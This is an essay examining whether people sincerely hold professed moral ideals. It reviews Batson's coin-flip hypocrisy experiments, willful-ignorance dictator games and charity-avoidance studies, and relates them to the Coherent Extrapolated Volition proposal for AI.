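# Moral hypocrisy and whether people sincerely hold the ideals they profess

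## What it means to extrapolate "the people we wished we were"

Many people say they would like to be more generous, fair or honest than they are. Moral philosophers have long asked how far they mean it, and psychologists now run experiments on the question. Much of that research concerns moral hypocrisy, which the psychologist C. Daniel Batson defines in *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011) as the motive to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the cost of being moral. He contrasts it with moral integrity, the motive to actually be moral. In everyday speech a hypocrite is anyone who fails to practise what they preach. Batson's definition is narrower, because people can fall short of their own standards without having this motive.

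Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they were closer to the people they wish to be. If some of those wishes are insincere, the AI could serve an ideal that nobody wants to live by.

### The proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins by distinguishing a decision from a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. To extrapolate a volition is to predict what someone would want under stated improvements. The only improvement Fred needs is to know that the diamond is in box B.

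For humanity as a whole, the AI would predict what we would choose if we knew more, could think faster and "were more the people we wished we were". It would also model people as maturing in one another's company, because Yudkowsky thinks that social life contributes to niceness. People's own wishes would determine which of their desires the AI counts and how it interprets the result.

The word "coherent" limits the AI to acting where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but leave the choice of toppings to them. The restatement also warns that CEV is far too complicated a goal for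 anyone's first attempt at building such an AI.

### Fred, Steve and the wish to be better

Yudkowsky includes the clause about the people we wished we were because any given human is, in his phrase, "inconsistent under reflection". We all have parts of ourselves that we would change if we could, and we want things that we do not want to want. He uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what, being human, we wish we were. An AI that served only what we are would serve our spite too, so he wants the extrapolation to include our wish to be humane.

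Yudkowsky's main example again involves Fred, who has now decided to murder a man named Steve. When questioned, Fred says that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky then supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind, as an AI might. We find that Fred holds a moral belief that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. We also find that Fred, who comes from an isolated people with its own myths, hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy one day and hate no one.

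Next, we extrapolate Fred's psychological growth. His desire to be free of hatred deepens over the years, even after he discovers that celestial beings of pure energy are a myth. We then look back through the history of his mind and learn that he wants to kill Steve because he hates Steve, and that his talk of protecting others is rationalization. Finally, we extrapolate a Fred with less hatred, who rejects the plan and is horrified at his earlier self.

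Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, meaning the present Fred would need a lot of education and argument before he saw it as obvious. He adds that if people could routinely modify their own minds, we would probably treat Fred's regret as we treat his regret over choosing the wrong box.

The conclusion depends on Fred's wish to be free of hatred being real, and Yudkowsky gives a reason to think it is, since the wish grows and outlasts the myth that first shaped it. But while he traces the desire to kill back to its cause and finds hatred behind the moral reason, he follows the wish not to hate only forward and never asks what lies behind it. Suppose Fred's people admire those who are above hatred, and Fred mostly wants their admiration. His wish could also deepen with age, and it could survive the loss of the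 myth for as long as the admiration lasted. The wish's persistence therefore shows that it does not depend on one false belief, but not that it would last without the admiration.

A professed ideal is a standard someone says they want to meet, or a kind of person they say they want to be, whatever their motive for saying so. The ideal is sincere if they would still want to live by it even if nobody ever knew whether they did. It is reputational if they profess it for the esteem it brings and would not want to live by it without that esteem. Someone who enjoys being thought honest can still hold honesty as a sincere ideal, as long as they would also want to be honest if nobody knew.

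Yudkowsky considered that the wish to be better might be rare. He guessed that most people have some such yearning, because it looks universal across cultures, but he called his own reasoning on this point worthless. His worry, a world in which only a fifth of people care about niceness, concerns people who lack the wish. People who profess it, and may even feel it, but would drop it in private are harder to deal with, because outwardly they look the same as the people the clause is meant for.

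The Arbital restatement partly addresses this. It replaces "the people we wished we were" with perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, or a better ability to modify oneself. In one of its examples, a person wants green shoes outlawed and believes they want this out of goodness of heart. A printout of their own emotions would show them how much bitterness they feel towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind. A similar printout might show someone that they praise generosity because their friends admire it. But the restatement leaves open which parts of the self should control which others, and that is most of the difficulty with a reputational ideal.

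### Four ways to fall short

Suppose a man tells his friends that he wishes he gave more to charity. He earns a comfortable salary and could set up a monthly payment in five minutes, but year after year he gives almost nothing. There are at least four possible explanations for the gap between what he says and what he does.

A man who professes generosity but keeps his money may suffer from weakness of will, which philosophers usually describe as acting against one's better judgment, meaning one's overall judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) opens with Julie, who knowingly picks the more expensive of two options, perhaps a week in Paris over a week in Peoria. She is not weak-willed, because price is only one consideration and she thinks Paris is better overall. Similarly, a man who grants that giving would be generous, but thinks on balance that he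 should keep his money, is not weak-willed when he keeps it. He is weak-willed if he thinks he should give, all things considered, and does not. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* describes a related category, "overpowered integrity", for people who at first intend to be moral but abandon that goal once they see what they would have to sacrifice. The paper reports evidence of both overpowered integrity and moral hypocrisy.

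Or he may have changed his mind. He pledged a tenth of his income at twenty-five, now doubts that charities do much good, and still talks as he used to out of habit. This can overlap with weakness of will. *What in the world is weakness of will?* distinguishes acting against one's best judgment from revising a resolution too readily, and notes that the two typically go together. A man who resolves every January to give and decides by February that the resolution was unrealistic has changed his mind, but rather too readily.

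He may be deceiving himself, which can be hard to tell from an honest change of mind. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, a philosophical paper on what hypocrisy is, gives the example of Polly, a new PhD in geology who says that it would be deeply immoral to work for an oil company. Then she hears that the starting salary is $500,000, and a few weeks later she has taken such a job. She explains that the climate science turned out to be murkier than she had thought. Perhaps the salary merely prompted her to read more, and she read fairly. Perhaps she wanted the job, read selectively, and now believes that she weighed the evidence well. Or perhaps her beliefs gradually changed to suit the salary and she never asked why. The man with the unopened charity appeals could give a very similar explanation about overheads and waste, and it could have come about in any of these ways.

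The remaining explanation is that his ideal is reputational. He keeps it because saying "I wish I gave more" makes him sound warm and modest without requiring anything of him. He may be deceiving himself rather than consciously lying, because an ideal can persist for the sake of reputation even if he believes he holds it sincerely.

*Toward Honest Ideals*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that this last explanation is the usual one. According to the post, we probably favour our ideals more when we are talking than when we are acting, when the act demands little of us, when others can see and remember it, when those watching matter to us, and when they can reward us soon. To Hanson, this looks more like a detailed plan for weighing a better image against the burden of acting than like random distraction, even though we like to say that we really want to follow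 our ideals and that distractions or weakness of will get in the way. If a company followed its environmental principles only where the publicity outweighed the expense, we would call it a cynical public relations strategy, even if its spokespeople believed what they said.

The analogy is good, but the list behind it is mostly conjecture, and some items are stronger evidence than others. Sensitivity to cost tells us little, because a sincere man with a weak will also gives more when giving costs him less. Sensitivity to who is watching is much better evidence for Hanson's view, though it is not decisive, since a man who knows his own weakness may tell his friends about a pledge so that they will hold him to it.

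### Where extrapolation goes wrong

If the man is weak-willed, extrapolation does what Yudkowsky intended. With more self-control, he would set up the monthly payment and be glad he did. If he has changed his mind, that causes little trouble as long as the AI models his present mind rather than relying on what he said at twenty-five. If he changed it because of bad information, the clause about knowing more should correct the mistake.

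If he is deceiving himself, the result depends on what he is deceiving himself about. He may blame bad charities for his failure to give when the real reason is stinginess, which he sincerely wants to be rid of. In that case he resembles Fred, and seeing himself clearly would help. But he may be deceiving himself about having the ideal at all.

If a man professes generosity only to be thought generous, an AI that takes him at his word will be misled. It would model a more generous version of him and act on that version's wishes, though he never wanted to be that person. The poor might benefit, but the proposal is supposed to find out what people want, and the AI would have mistaken what they applaud for what they want. The mistake might also grow when the AI combines many people. In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherence increases as more people actively agree, and people who profess ideals to win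 esteem will tend to profess the ones everybody admires. Their agreement could then look stronger than anything they privately want. An AI could just as easily make the opposite mistake, assuming all such talk is show and discarding the wishes of people who mean it.

An AI could avoid both mistakes if it knew why a person failed to live up to an ideal, but the failure alone does not show why. Denys Turner argues in *Moral Weakness, Self-Deception and Self-Knowledge* that even the person who fails cannot tell at the time whether he is weak-willed or deceiving himself. A weak-willed man believes that he is doing something he thinks he ought not to do, and a man who only deceives himself that he holds the moral belief has exactly the same thoughts. A single telling inconsistency does not settle the question either. Turner imagines a father who punishes his son but never his daughter for the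 same things, and counts this as equally strong evidence for weakness and for self-deception.

Confessing to weakness does not settle the question either, and may itself be self-deception. Turner counts the false admission of moral weakness as one form of self-deception. It is uncomfortable, but less so than admitting that one never held the belief, and it preserves a flattering view of oneself. "I wish I gave more" is an admission of this kind. Guilt is not a much better guide. The paper that describes Polly also describes a preacher who condemns homosexual sex and has it. In one version, he is overcome with guilt, resigns, discloses what he did and never repeats it. In another, he feels real guilt each time but carries on, and avoids dwelling on the guilt because that would hurt his image of himself as pious.

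Turner also points out that "what he really wants" can mean either the desires that cause a man's actions or the desires he identifies with and would rather have acted on. In the first sense, the man who never gives wants to keep his money. Yudkowsky's clause favours the second sense, which is reasonable for Fred. But people may identify with a desire because doing so makes them look good, to others or to themselves.

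Turner's remedy is to consider the failures together instead of explaining them one at a time. The man can account for each year separately (the new roof, the charity with the overpaid director, the appeal that came while he was away), and every account may be true. A pattern appears only when someone compares the years, and even then Turner thinks the judgment will be fairly uncertain. Experimenters have tried a quicker method. They give people a way to look fair without being fair and see how many use it.

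## Experiments in which people choose to look fair

In Batson's best-known experiments, a student comes to a laboratory for what she believes is a study of rewards and performance. The experimenter explains that there are two participants and two tasks. One task earns raffle tickets towards a $30 prize, and the other is dull and earns nothing. The student has to decide who does which, alone and behind a closed door. The other participant, who does not in fact exist, will never meet her or know that anyone made a choice.

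### The two tasks and the coin

Batson and colleagues (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, put 80 female undergraduates in this position across three small studies. In Study 1, where the experimenters did not mention morality, 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task. Most were candid about acting selfishly, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. The philosopher Maureen Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports that participants who took the better task rated the morality of their choice 4.4 on average on a nine-point scale, while those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4.

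In Study 2 the experimenters added that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, and they supplied a coin that participants could flip if they wished. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task.

If ten people each flip a fair coin, nine or more will win only about 1% of the time (in 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences). Some of the nine who took the better task therefore almost certainly lost the flip. About five of the ten should have lost, so if only one ended up with the dull task, about four of the five losers overrode the result. In any study of this kind, subtracting 50 from the percentage of flippers who took the better task and doubling the result gives the approximate percentage of losers who overrode the coin.

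People who only wanted the better task could take it without flipping the coin, and nine of the ten who didn't flip did so. The coin therefore made no difference to who got the raffle tickets, but it greatly affected how people judged themselves. Sie gives an average rating of 7.11 for those who took the better task after flipping, against 3.56 for those who never flipped. Batson sees hypocrisy here because flipping makes the choice look fair, even to the person making it, while ignoring the result lets that person take the better task anyway.

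In Study 3, participants could be fair in a different way, by accepting an assignment the experimenter had already made. They were significantly more likely to accept it when it gave them the better task.

Later versions changed the audience and the stakes. According to Sie, when the experimenters said that the other participant would learn how the tasks had been assigned, 80% of people flipped the coin, but the flipper got the better task just as often as before. When poor performance on the worse task would bring electric shocks, only 30% flipped, and the share taking the better task rose to 100%. The audience result is more revealing than the shock result, because having an audience led more people to use a procedure that looks fair without making the outcome any fairer.

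### Larger samples

With only ten flips, a 95% confidence interval around nine out of ten runs from about 55% to almost 100%, so the share of losers who overrode the coin could have been anything from one in ten to nearly all of them. Other researchers have since run the experiment with more people.

Defever repeated Batson's experiment with the original materials and 161 students for a master's thesis, *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (2016). Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange ran a version online in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (2019). Their participants had two arithmetic tasks, one of 5 minutes and one of 20, and decided which to do themselves and which to give to an anonymous partner. In two of the three studies, they could flip their own coin to decide.

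| Study | Used the coin | Took the better task after flipping | Estimated share of losers who overrode the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson and colleagues, Study 2 | 10 of 20 | 90% | 80% |
| Defever | 81 of 161 | 70% | 41% |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 1 | 101 of 218 | 68% | 37% |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 3 | 242 of 607 | 69% | 39% |

The effect is real, but in the larger studies it is about half the size the original result implied. Defever also counted cheaters directly by filming the flips, and found 16 people who lost and took the better task anyway. Only 24 flippers gave the better task away, so at least 40% of the losers cheated, which fits the estimate.

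In these larger studies, about three in five people who lost the coin flip gave up the better task, even though those flipping their own coins at home could have claimed a win without any risk of being caught. Someone who only wanted to look fair had no reason to admit losing, because a win looks just as fair to anyone who cannot see the coin. These honest losers are the best evidence in the coin experiments that some people want to be fair.

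Open selfishness was also more common than hypocrisy. In Defever's sample, 63 people took the better task without flipping the coin, while 16 flipped it, lost, and took the better task anyway. Some of those who won the flip would presumably have ignored a loss too, but even doubling the 16 to account for them gives only 32.

The original participants may also have been unrepresentative. They were all women, and in Defever's sample women's odds of taking the better task were about two and a half times men's. But he had not predicted this difference, and it was one of many results, so it may not replicate.

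In one study, Dong and colleagues replaced the coin with a computerized randomizer that always gave the user the 20-minute task. Of the people who chose to use it, 88% then started the 5-minute task, compared with under 40% in two other versions of the experiment. Dong and colleagues had spelled out in the instructions that participants would start their assigned task themselves, so that they would notice the chance to cheat. Some participants may also have doubted that the randomizer was random. Whatever the cause, the difference suggests that private fairness depends heavily on how researchers present the choice.

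Another finding called moral hypocrisy has held up less well. In 2007 the psychologists Valdesolo and DeSteno found that people forgave transgressions more readily when a member of their own group had committed them. Robertson and colleagues (2024) reran that study with 610 Americans in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, and FORRT lists the attempt as failed in the *Moral Hypocrisy* entry of its replication atlas. The replication tested how people judge others, so its failure doesn't bear on the coin results.

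### Seeing oneself as fair

People can override a coin flip and still think reasonably well of what they did. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, considered two possible explanations. People might misread their own behaviour, for instance by flipping the coin without first deciding what each side meant. Or they might recognise what they had done but avoid comparing it with their standards.

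To rule out misreading, the experimenters labelled the coin so that one side gave the better task to the participant and the other gave it to the other person. The flips still did not produce a fair result, so people do not need an ambiguous coin to cheat.

Batson and colleagues then put participants in front of a mirror to try to make them compare their behavior with their moral standard, since earlier experimenters had found that people who can see themselves cheat less. Among those who flipped the coin facing the mirror, exactly half took the better task, as expected from a fair coin. Even among those who did not flip, the share taking the better task dropped to 62%. The researchers concluded that avoiding the comparison matters a great deal. On this account, people hold the standard but can cheat as long as nothing makes them compare their behavior with it.

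If that were right, it would be evidence that the standard was in some sense the participants' own. But Defever points out that only ten people flipped the coin in front of the mirror. If about 70% of flippers normally end up with the better task, as in the larger studies, then five or fewer out of ten will do so about 15% of the time even if the mirror has no effect. His own experiment found no such effect. Flippers took the better task 68% of the time with no mirror showing, 73% with one mirror and 70% when mirrors surrounded them.

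Defever had expected mirrors to work because seeing a face in one might make people feel that someone else was watching. Their fairness would then have more to do with reputation than with conscience. His mirrors had no effect, so he could not tell the two explanations apart.

In Study 3 of the 1999 paper, Batson and colleagues heightened self-awareness again but did not bring up fairness beforehand. This time participants adjusted their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally. Sie reports that of the 14 people in this condition, four said that giving oneself the better task was the most moral choice, and five said that there was no morally right way to divide the tasks.

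These self-ratings mix cheats with honest people who won the flip and had every right to feel good about taking the better task. Enough honest winners could have raised the average for everybody who flipped. *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* (Batson, Thompson and Chen, 2002) tested this possibility by rating the cheats separately. Sie describes how the experimenters secretly watched the flips, using coloured labels that they could make out through a tiny gap in the paper over a window. Even the people who overrode the coin claimed some credit for having flipped it, rating their morality at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who took the better task without flipping. The paper also found no support for the idea that people cheat because social standards are not on their minds at that moment.

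The credit was modest, though, since a rating of 5.56 is barely above the middle of a nine-point scale. In Defever's study, the people who overrode the coin gave themselves 5.06, the people who never flipped and took the better task gave themselves 4.32, and the honest winners gave themselves 7.71. Defever reports a reliable difference only between the honest winners and the rest. Thirteen of his 16 cheats still said that the most moral course was to flip a coin or to give the better task away. People who had fully deceived themselves would presumably have rated themselves as highly as the honest winners did, so the cheats were probably partly aware of what they had done.

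The 2002 paper also bears more directly on professed ideals. Batson's group had found that measures of people's sense of personal moral responsibility did not predict whether they would act fairly. People who honestly won the coin flip could be hiding a link here too, because winners behave the same way whether their principles are weak or strong. Batson and colleagues found no support for this explanation either.

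Dong and colleagues' results are more mixed. They asked participants how much they identified with being caring, fair, honest and so on, using statements such as "It would make me feel good to have these characteristics". Agreeing with such a statement comes close to professing an ideal. In their largest study, people who scored higher were less likely to take the shorter task openly, but when they flipped their own coin in private, they were no less likely to end up with it. But higher scorers did cheat less with the rigged randomizer.

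Dong and colleagues suspect that participants in the rigged study worried that the researchers could trace what they did. They may have, but 88% of users overcame that worry, so it cannot have been very strong. It may matter more that everybody who used the randomizer lost, so the study tested every user's honesty. When people flip a fair coin, about half win and face no temptation, which makes a modest link between ideals and honesty easy to miss.

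### What people intended when they flipped

Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, concluded from these experiments that there was considerable evidence of moral hypocrisy and little of moral integrity. If he is right, the people who flipped the coin and then overrode the result held fairness as a reputational ideal, though they wanted to look fair to themselves as well as to others. Other researchers accept that some people cheat but disagree about what these people were thinking when they picked up the coin.

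Lönnqvist and colleagues (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, take the least flattering view. They ran three studies with 256 participants in all, using the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. In one study, people said one thing and did another. In another, people behaved differently when the decision affected their pay than when it had no consequences. In the last, participants were willing to let a supposedly fair coin toss decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result.

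That preference is hard to square with self-deception. People who have convinced themselves that they will honour the coin toss have no reason to avoid a coin they cannot fudge, so avoiding it suggests they know they will fudge the result if they lose. Lönnqvist and colleagues also found that hypocrisy was associated with conformity values, which concern meeting other people's expectations, and they read this as a desire to look moral to others. On their account, the hypocrites professed fairness for the sake of their reputation, and knew it. But universalism values, which involve concern for everyone's welfare, predicted moral integrity in two of the three studies, so some participants seem to have sincerely valued fairness.

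Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, interpret the cheating more charitably. They argue that most people who flip the coin hope to win honestly, which would give them the better task with a clear conscience. They look for a way out only if they lose. Because the flip was optional, they can then tell themselves that they were entitled from the start to take the better task. One of the researchers describes the work and gives the main figures in an INSEAD Knowledge article, *We All Want to Be Good*.

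In a preliminary study, people rated how happy various outcomes would make them on a seven-point scale. Winning the better task by a coin flip scored 5.91, taking it outright scored 5.24, and losing it by a coin flip scored 3.58. A binding flip would therefore average about 4.75, so anyone who cared only about their own happiness should skip it and take the task. An optional flip is much more attractive, because a winner gets the happiest outcome and a loser can still take the task. Since it appeals both to people who hope to win honestly and to people who plan to cheat, researchers cannot use Batson's optional coin flip to distinguish between them.

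Lin and Miller reminded 804 people that a coin toss is widely considered the fairest way to assign tasks, then offered them a randomizer whose decision would be final. The better task came with a chance of a $10 bonus. The randomizer was optional, and 495 people (62%) chose it, giving up a guarantee of the better task for an even chance at it, with no way to cheat. Some may have done so to look fair to the researchers, but Batson's hypocrite tries to look fair without giving up the advantage.

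Another of Lin and Miller's studies made the randomizer optional, and 54% of participants used it. When the result went against them, some "un-clicked" the randomizer, as if they had never used it, and then assigned themselves the better task. Winners were much less likely to do this, which makes careless clicking an unlikely explanation. Of the losers who assigned the tasks as if following the randomizer, about half actually followed it. The un-clicking fits Lin and Miller's account fairly well, since someone who used the randomizer only for the credit would want to keep the credit. Those who un-clicked may also have been trying to hide the evidence.

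Lönnqvist and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the 62% who chose a binding flip. The difference between dividing money and dividing tasks may explain some of the conflict, as may Lin and Miller's reminder about fairness. Batson's own group gives another reason to doubt that people accept a coin only when they can fudge the result. In the work behind *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, participants could let the experimenter flip the coin for them. Sie reports that 80% of those who decided to use the coin chose this option, which left them no room to cheat. When the experimenters added the threat of mild electric shocks, the figure fell to 25%, and half of the participants gave themselves the better task without a flip. Many people will therefore bind themselves to a fair procedure when they risk little by it, but far fewer will when they risk a shock. Lönnqvist and colleagues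 have probably described some of the people who use a coin, but they have not described all of them.

Even on Lin and Miller's account, not every cheat is sincere, because hoping to win fairly is different from wanting to be fair. A person might flip the coin because winning would give her both the raffle tickets and a good opinion of herself, without ever thinking about what she would do if she lost. If she also wanted to treat the other person fairly but gave in when she saw the result, she could be sincere but weak-willed. If she wanted only the pleasant feeling of winning honestly, she never wanted to live by an ideal of fairness. In either case she would flip, lose and make the same excuse, so her behaviour would not show which was true. The motives of the losers who honoured the result are clearer, because they did so even though it meant giving up the raffle tickets.

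### Whether the principle was their own

All of these interpretations assume that participants who took the better task broke a standard they accepted. Sie doubts this. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help someone pick up spilled groceries and both spot an expensive-looking bracelet within reach. Each has an equal claim, so it would be awkward for one of them simply to grab it. But if one person arrives first and sees the bracelet before the other gets there, few of us would think she has to offer the other a coin toss. Even if they arrive together, one may count as the lucky finder just because a large cereal box blocks the other's view.

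Batson's participants are much like the person who got there first. They get to choose, and the other participant is out of sight and will not know that they had a choice. Offering an equal chance would be kind, but Sie thinks that everyday morality does not demand it. She therefore argues that participants may have made one of two mistakes. They may have wrongly believed that the equal-chance principle applied to them, because the experimenter had brought up fairness. Or they may have taken a question about the moral thing to do as one about the most admirable thing to do, and named an ideal that they do not think anyone has to live up to.

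Fernández-Dols, Aguilar and colleagues (2010), in *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?*, argue that Batson's instructions made two contradictory demands. The experimenter left participants free to pursue their own interest in private but also invited them to agree publicly that a more generous procedure was best, and cooperative participants did both. When the researchers removed either demand, the apparent hypocrisy disappeared.

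Sie also reinterprets the results for people who faced the mirror without first hearing about fairness. Batson thought they bent their standards to suit themselves. Sie suggests that self-awareness may have given them a more honest view of the principles they live by. She cites research in which people predicted their own behaviour better when asked separately what they would do in an ideal world and what they would really do. Without the separate questions, people tend to describe what they would ideally do.

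This explains why so many people took the better task without flipping. It explains less well why others flipped the coin and then overrode it. If they thought themselves entitled to the better task, they could have taken it without flipping, as many did. Sie replies that merely calling a principle moral gives it a strong pull on people, even when they would reject it on reflection, and that the pull can be strong enough to make them deceive themselves. She takes this as a sign of how much people care about morality. But she describes the finding as people caring a great deal about appearing to act morally, and they could do that while caring much less about acting morally.

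Participants' answers also count somewhat against Sie's view. In Defever's study, only 13 of 161 people said that the decision was not morally relevant, and only two said that the most moral course was to take the better task. Sie can fairly reply that the question encourages people to give idealized answers, and another questionnaire seems unlikely to settle the matter.

If Sie is right, overriding the coin does not show that a person's wider ideal of fairness is insincere. The same student might split a restaurant bill scrupulously, or own up when a cashier gives her too much change. But Sie's argument also weakens the evidence that the honest losers were sincere. Some of them may have given up the better task only because a stranger had called an equal chance fair a few minutes earlier, and they might not follow that rule elsewhere.

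## Experiments in which people avoid knowing or being asked

Batson's coin let people look fair while choosing unfairly. Economists have studied simpler forms of evasion, in which people avoid finding out that a choice hurts someone or avoid the choice altogether. In these experiments nobody recommends a fair procedure first, so Sie's objection that participants were following the experimenter's hint is weaker here.

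### The dictator game

Most of this research builds on the dictator game, which Lönnqvist and colleagues also used. One player, the dictator, divides money between herself and an anonymous stranger. They play only once and never swap roles, so she gains nothing by being generous. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) reports that dictators in earlier studies gave away 20 to 30% on average.

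Dictators may share because they care about the stranger, or because they dislike looking selfish, even to someone who will never learn their names. The second motive is possible because the stranger usually knows what the dictator was free to do. To separate the two motives, researchers leave dictators as free to share as before and add a way to keep the money without looking selfish.

### Choosing not to look

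Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, reduced the game to two options. Option A pays the chooser $6 and the other person $1, while option B pays them $5 each, so choosing B costs the chooser $1 and gives the other person $4 more. In one version, the chooser sees all the payoffs. In the other, she sees only her own, and the other person's payoffs are equally likely to be as above or swapped between the two options.

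| | Original payoffs (chooser / other) | Swapped payoffs (chooser / other) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

She can click a button to find out for free which column applies. If it is the swapped one, option A is better for both of them and she has nothing to feel bad about. Someone who wanted to be fair would click, because otherwise she cannot tell which option is fair. But 44% of participants chose without clicking, according to the review *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025). Researchers call this willful ignorance, and the excuse it provides ("I didn't know") moral wiggle room.

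This result has replicated better than Batson's. Grossman and Hua found that, across 14 published studies, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant, though the rate varied from 16% to 73%. A larger meta-analysis of 6,531 participants, *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), put the rate at 40% and estimated that the option of staying ignorant reduces altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, reports that 55% of people chose the altruistic option when they could see its effects and 39% did when they had to ask.

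### How much of the ignorance is an excuse

A person who hasn't clicked has little reason to choose option B. The other person will get $3 on average either way, so the only difference the chooser can see is her own extra dollar. As tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, ignorance will therefore lead to selfish choices whatever caused it, including boredom.

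Vu and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that people skipped the button only through boredom or inattention. They compared people who clicked to see the payoffs with people who saw them automatically. If boredom or inattention were the only reason for skipping, the two groups should have been about equally generous. Those who clicked were seven percentage points more generous, and the researchers concluded that people stay ignorant at least partly to avoid judging themselves.

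But the seven points could have another explanation. People who are selfish and comfortable with it have no reason to click either, because nothing they could learn would change their choice. If fewer of them click, the clickers would look more generous even if nobody was seeking an excuse.

The pooled figures give a rough estimate of how many people the excuse could have affected. Of 100 people, about 55 would choose generously if they saw the payoffs. When the payoffs are hidden, 60 click to see them, and about 37 of those (62%) choose generously. If the clickers behave as they would have anyway, the other 18 generous people must be among the 40 who did not click. So a little under half of those who stayed ignorant would have been generous if they had known, though some of these 18 were probably just inattentive. The remaining 22 would have taken the $6 regardless, but some may have preferred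 not to know what it cost the other person.

tho Pesch and colleagues examined these motives more directly by following the same 878 people through several kinds of decision over about ten days. In one, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they divided it between two charities, and had to choose between a more equal split and a larger total. In the third they also gave to two charities, but one option was simply better. Participants made each decision once with every payoff visible and once with some hidden behind a button.

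People can be seeking an excuse for selfishness only when their own money is at stake. When it was, 22.5% of participants did not look at the information. But 20.4% also did not look when choosing between an equal split and a larger total, and 13.5% did not look even when one option was simply better. Many people evidently skip information for reasons unrelated to selfishness.

When participants' own money was at stake, 40.8% of the decisions to stay ignorant came from people who looked in both of the other cases. About half of these people also chose generously when they could see the payoffs and selfishly when they could avoid seeing them. This subgroup made 21.2% of the decisions to stay ignorant and fits the excuse-seeking account best. A third of the decisions came from people who never looked, which suggests inattention, and 18.9% came from people who seemed to be avoiding difficult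 trade-offs.

These percentages are approximate, because participants made each decision only once in each form and looked more often as the study went on. In the sample, 17% chose generously when they saw the payoffs and selfishly when they could avoid them, as expected if people use ignorance as an excuse. Only 3.4% did the reverse, which no excuse would explain, so chance accounts for little of the switching.

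Inattention cannot explain everything either, since Grossman and Hua report that participants readily click the button when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. In one of Grossman's experiments, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose between looking and not looking than when not looking was the default. This is perhaps because not looking works best as an excuse when it could be mistaken for an oversight, though a forced choice would also prompt people who were not paying attention. The effect is also fragile in other ways. Grossman and Hua mention null results in Norwegian samples and in some donation experiments, and pilot studies in which small changes of wording had large effects.

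### Paying to leave

Participants in these experiments can stay ignorant for free, so the results cannot show how much people would give up to avoid being generous. Dana, Cain and Dawes made avoidance cost money. They asked 40 dictators to divide $10 with a stranger, then offered each dictator $9 to leave before the stranger had heard anything about the game. If the dictator accepted, the stranger would get nothing and would never know there had been money to share.

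A dictator who cares only about how the money is divided has no reason to accept the offer. A selfish dictator does better by keeping the whole $10, and a generous one can keep $9 and give the stranger $1. Eleven of the 40 accepted anyway, and nine of those had just decided to share. None of the eleven could have been trying to avoid a difficult decision, because they had already decided how to divide the money.

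A second study added a private version of the game, in which any gift reached the stranger as part of his payment for an unrelated task, so he would never learn that someone had decided how much to give him. Only one dictator paid to leave this version. If people were leaving to escape responsibility for the stranger, they should have left the private game too. Dana, Cain and Dawes conclude that people often give to avoid disappointing someone's expectations, rather than because they care about that person's welfare.

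They compare this with crossing the street to avoid a beggar, and cite an older telephone experiment by Gaertner. A caller whose voice suggested that he was Black told white Americans that he had spent his last dime on a wrong number, and asked them to phone for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could.

About 18 of the 40 dictators in the first study turned down the $9 and shared, which was two-thirds of those who had planned to share. Dana, Cain and Dawes accept that some people care about the recipient, and these 18 are the most likely examples. But the recipient would learn of the gift if the dictator stayed in the game, so someone who enjoyed being thought generous also had a reason to stay.

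### Avoiding the collector at the door

Students who give up a dollar in a laboratory may not be typical of people who give to charity. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent collectors to 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of a local children's hospital and an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. Some households got no warning, some found a flyer on the doorknob the day before giving the hour of the visit, and some got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

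People who enjoy giving should use a warning to make sure they are at home, while people who give because refusing is unpleasant should use it to avoid the visit. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by nearly a quarter.

The plain flyer did not reduce donations, which could mean that willing donors stayed in while reluctant ones stayed out. The box reduced the share of households that gave to the hospital from 7% to about 5%, and the share that gave to the other charity from 5% to about 3%. Only gifts of up to $10 became less common, so the missing donors were mostly people who would have handed over a small sum to end an awkward conversation. If they merely disliked talking to strangers, they could still have posted a cheque or given online, but only one household in the experiment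 did.

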